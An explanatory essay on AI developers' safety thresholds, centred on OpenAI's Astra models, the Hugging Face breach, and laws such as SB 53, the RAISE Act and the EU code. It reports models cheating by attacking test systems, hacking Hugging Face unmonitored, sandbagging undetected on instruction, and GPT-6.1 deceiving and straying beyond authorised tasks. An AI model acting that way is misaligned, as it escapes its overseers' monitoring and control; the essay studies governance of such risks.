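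OpenAI did not report a complete halt to Astra's development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra was not involved, and says smaller-scale work continued afterwards under stricter controls. An accident therefore prompted the broadest pause, while the threshold led to stricter conditions for work on one model. The framework allowed development to resume once OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, so OpenAI largely controlled how long any halt would last. It released Astra 27 days after first saying the model might be Critical.

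OpenAI had evidence that the safeguards worked. In one test, models faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The previous model, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59%.

Other evidence was less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI was using this kind of monitoring as one of its safeguards. When testers told the model to do badly on a test without being noticed, it succeeded. Nobody had fixed in advance how much each result should count, so OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model, relied on its own judgement in deciding to release it.

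This case is partial evidence against the claim that companies will avoid declaring that they have reached a threshold if doing so would set them back. OpenAI made such a declaration even though its framework prescribed a halt. But a halt that the company can end within weeks is a much smaller burden than the years-long halt Karnofsky feared. Cyber capabilities are also hard to deny once a model has broken into a well-protected browser and operating system, as Astra did in OpenAI's tests.

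Responding to a trigger also requires people and systems to watch for it. OpenAI's chief scientist explained that the company was not monitoring the model that hacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

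Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the decision to rewrite the framework to both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding. OpenAI had a good reason to rewrite it, because the incident happened during internal testing and rules that mostly concern release would not have prevented it. But a company that rewrites its rules just after a model reaches a threshold can also make the next threshold easier to pass. Observers could check for this by applying the old and new rules to Astra and seeing which would have delayed it longer.

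### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

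OpenAI decided against GPT-6.1 because of how the model behaved, not because of a capability threshold; it had already released a Critical model. Since August the company had required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and for Astra it had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. Jain's account therefore suggests that some standard existed before the results came in. Outsiders do not know the pass mark, so they cannot tell whether the model failed a fixed test or whether managers weighed the results and decided against it.

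Either way, OpenAI gave up a planned product because of a safety finding, which shows that voluntary standards can affect commercial decisions. The company still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it was delayed only by weeks. A company could also adopt Anthropic's extra classifiers or OpenAI's August restrictions without losing its place among the leaders. None of these cases shows what a developer would do if the required response were to stop for a year.

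### What the law requires at a threshold

The companies' frameworks became a template for law. California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. Each developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and what protections it applies. The law does not set the thresholds or require developers to pause when a model reaches one.

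SB 53 makes it harder to quietly ignore a published promise. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If such a framework had included a promise to pause, breaking the promise would have been a violation, but removing it first, as Anthropic did in February, would not have been. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with these duties, which is far too little to make a company keep a promise if doing so meant losing its lead.

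Companies' strongest promises may not be in the documents that the law covers. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with SB 53. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for its duties in California and the European Union, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Keeping voluntary promises separate from legal compliance documents lets a company experiment with ambitious promises without legal risk, but it also makes those promises easier to abandon.

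New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version that the legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been a binding response to a trigger. Negotiations with the governor removed the ban. The Act now mainly requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Under that reporting rule, developers would not have to report a model that reaches a threshold without causing an incident.

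The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an enforceable if-then commitment. A developer that signs it must define in advance how much risk it will accept, including a safety margin. It may continue to develop, release or use a model only if the model's risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must take suitable measures, such as adding protections, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risk again. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, under which fines for these models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

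A fine of that size is at least fifteen times SB 53's maximum for a single violation and could cost a developer more than a moderate delay would. The developer still defines the acceptable risk and makes the first assessment, so the pressure Karnofsky described remains. A regulator that can question the assessment reduces this pressure only if it has enough information and expertise to disagree.

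### Auditors and speed limits

The voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, could help with the assessment. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

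An auditor has less to lose than the developer from finding that a model has crossed a threshold. But the companies hire the auditors, and an auditor that depends on AI companies for its income may hesitate to report a crossing. Anthropic's own policy rules out reviewers whose revenue and success depend entirely on companies like it. The same condition would be sensible for the Accord. Auditors also cannot make a company act on what they find. If the only consequence is a critical report, the Accord makes it harder for a company to hide a missed trigger but does little more to deter it from ignoring one.

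Dario Amodei's proposals for legislation in November went further and included speed limits on AI development. A limit that applied to every leading developer would address Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise, because no company would fall behind by obeying. It would also take effect without anyone having to prove that a particular model was dangerous, which has been the weakest part of thresholds for biological weapons. The limit would still have to cover foreign developers unless they were far enough behind, or the same problem would return between countries.

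Regulators would also need a way to measure speed, and Anthropic's difficulty defining faster AI progress suggests this will be hard. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate, so if the law set the limit at twice that rate, a developer could cite the bottom of the range to argue that it was well within the limit, and a regulator could cite the top to argue that it was far over. A limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to check, but it would have to tighten as training methods improved. The legislature would also have to decide in advance what happens when a company exceeds the limit, since a company would be better off paying a fine that was smaller than the value of a few months' lead.
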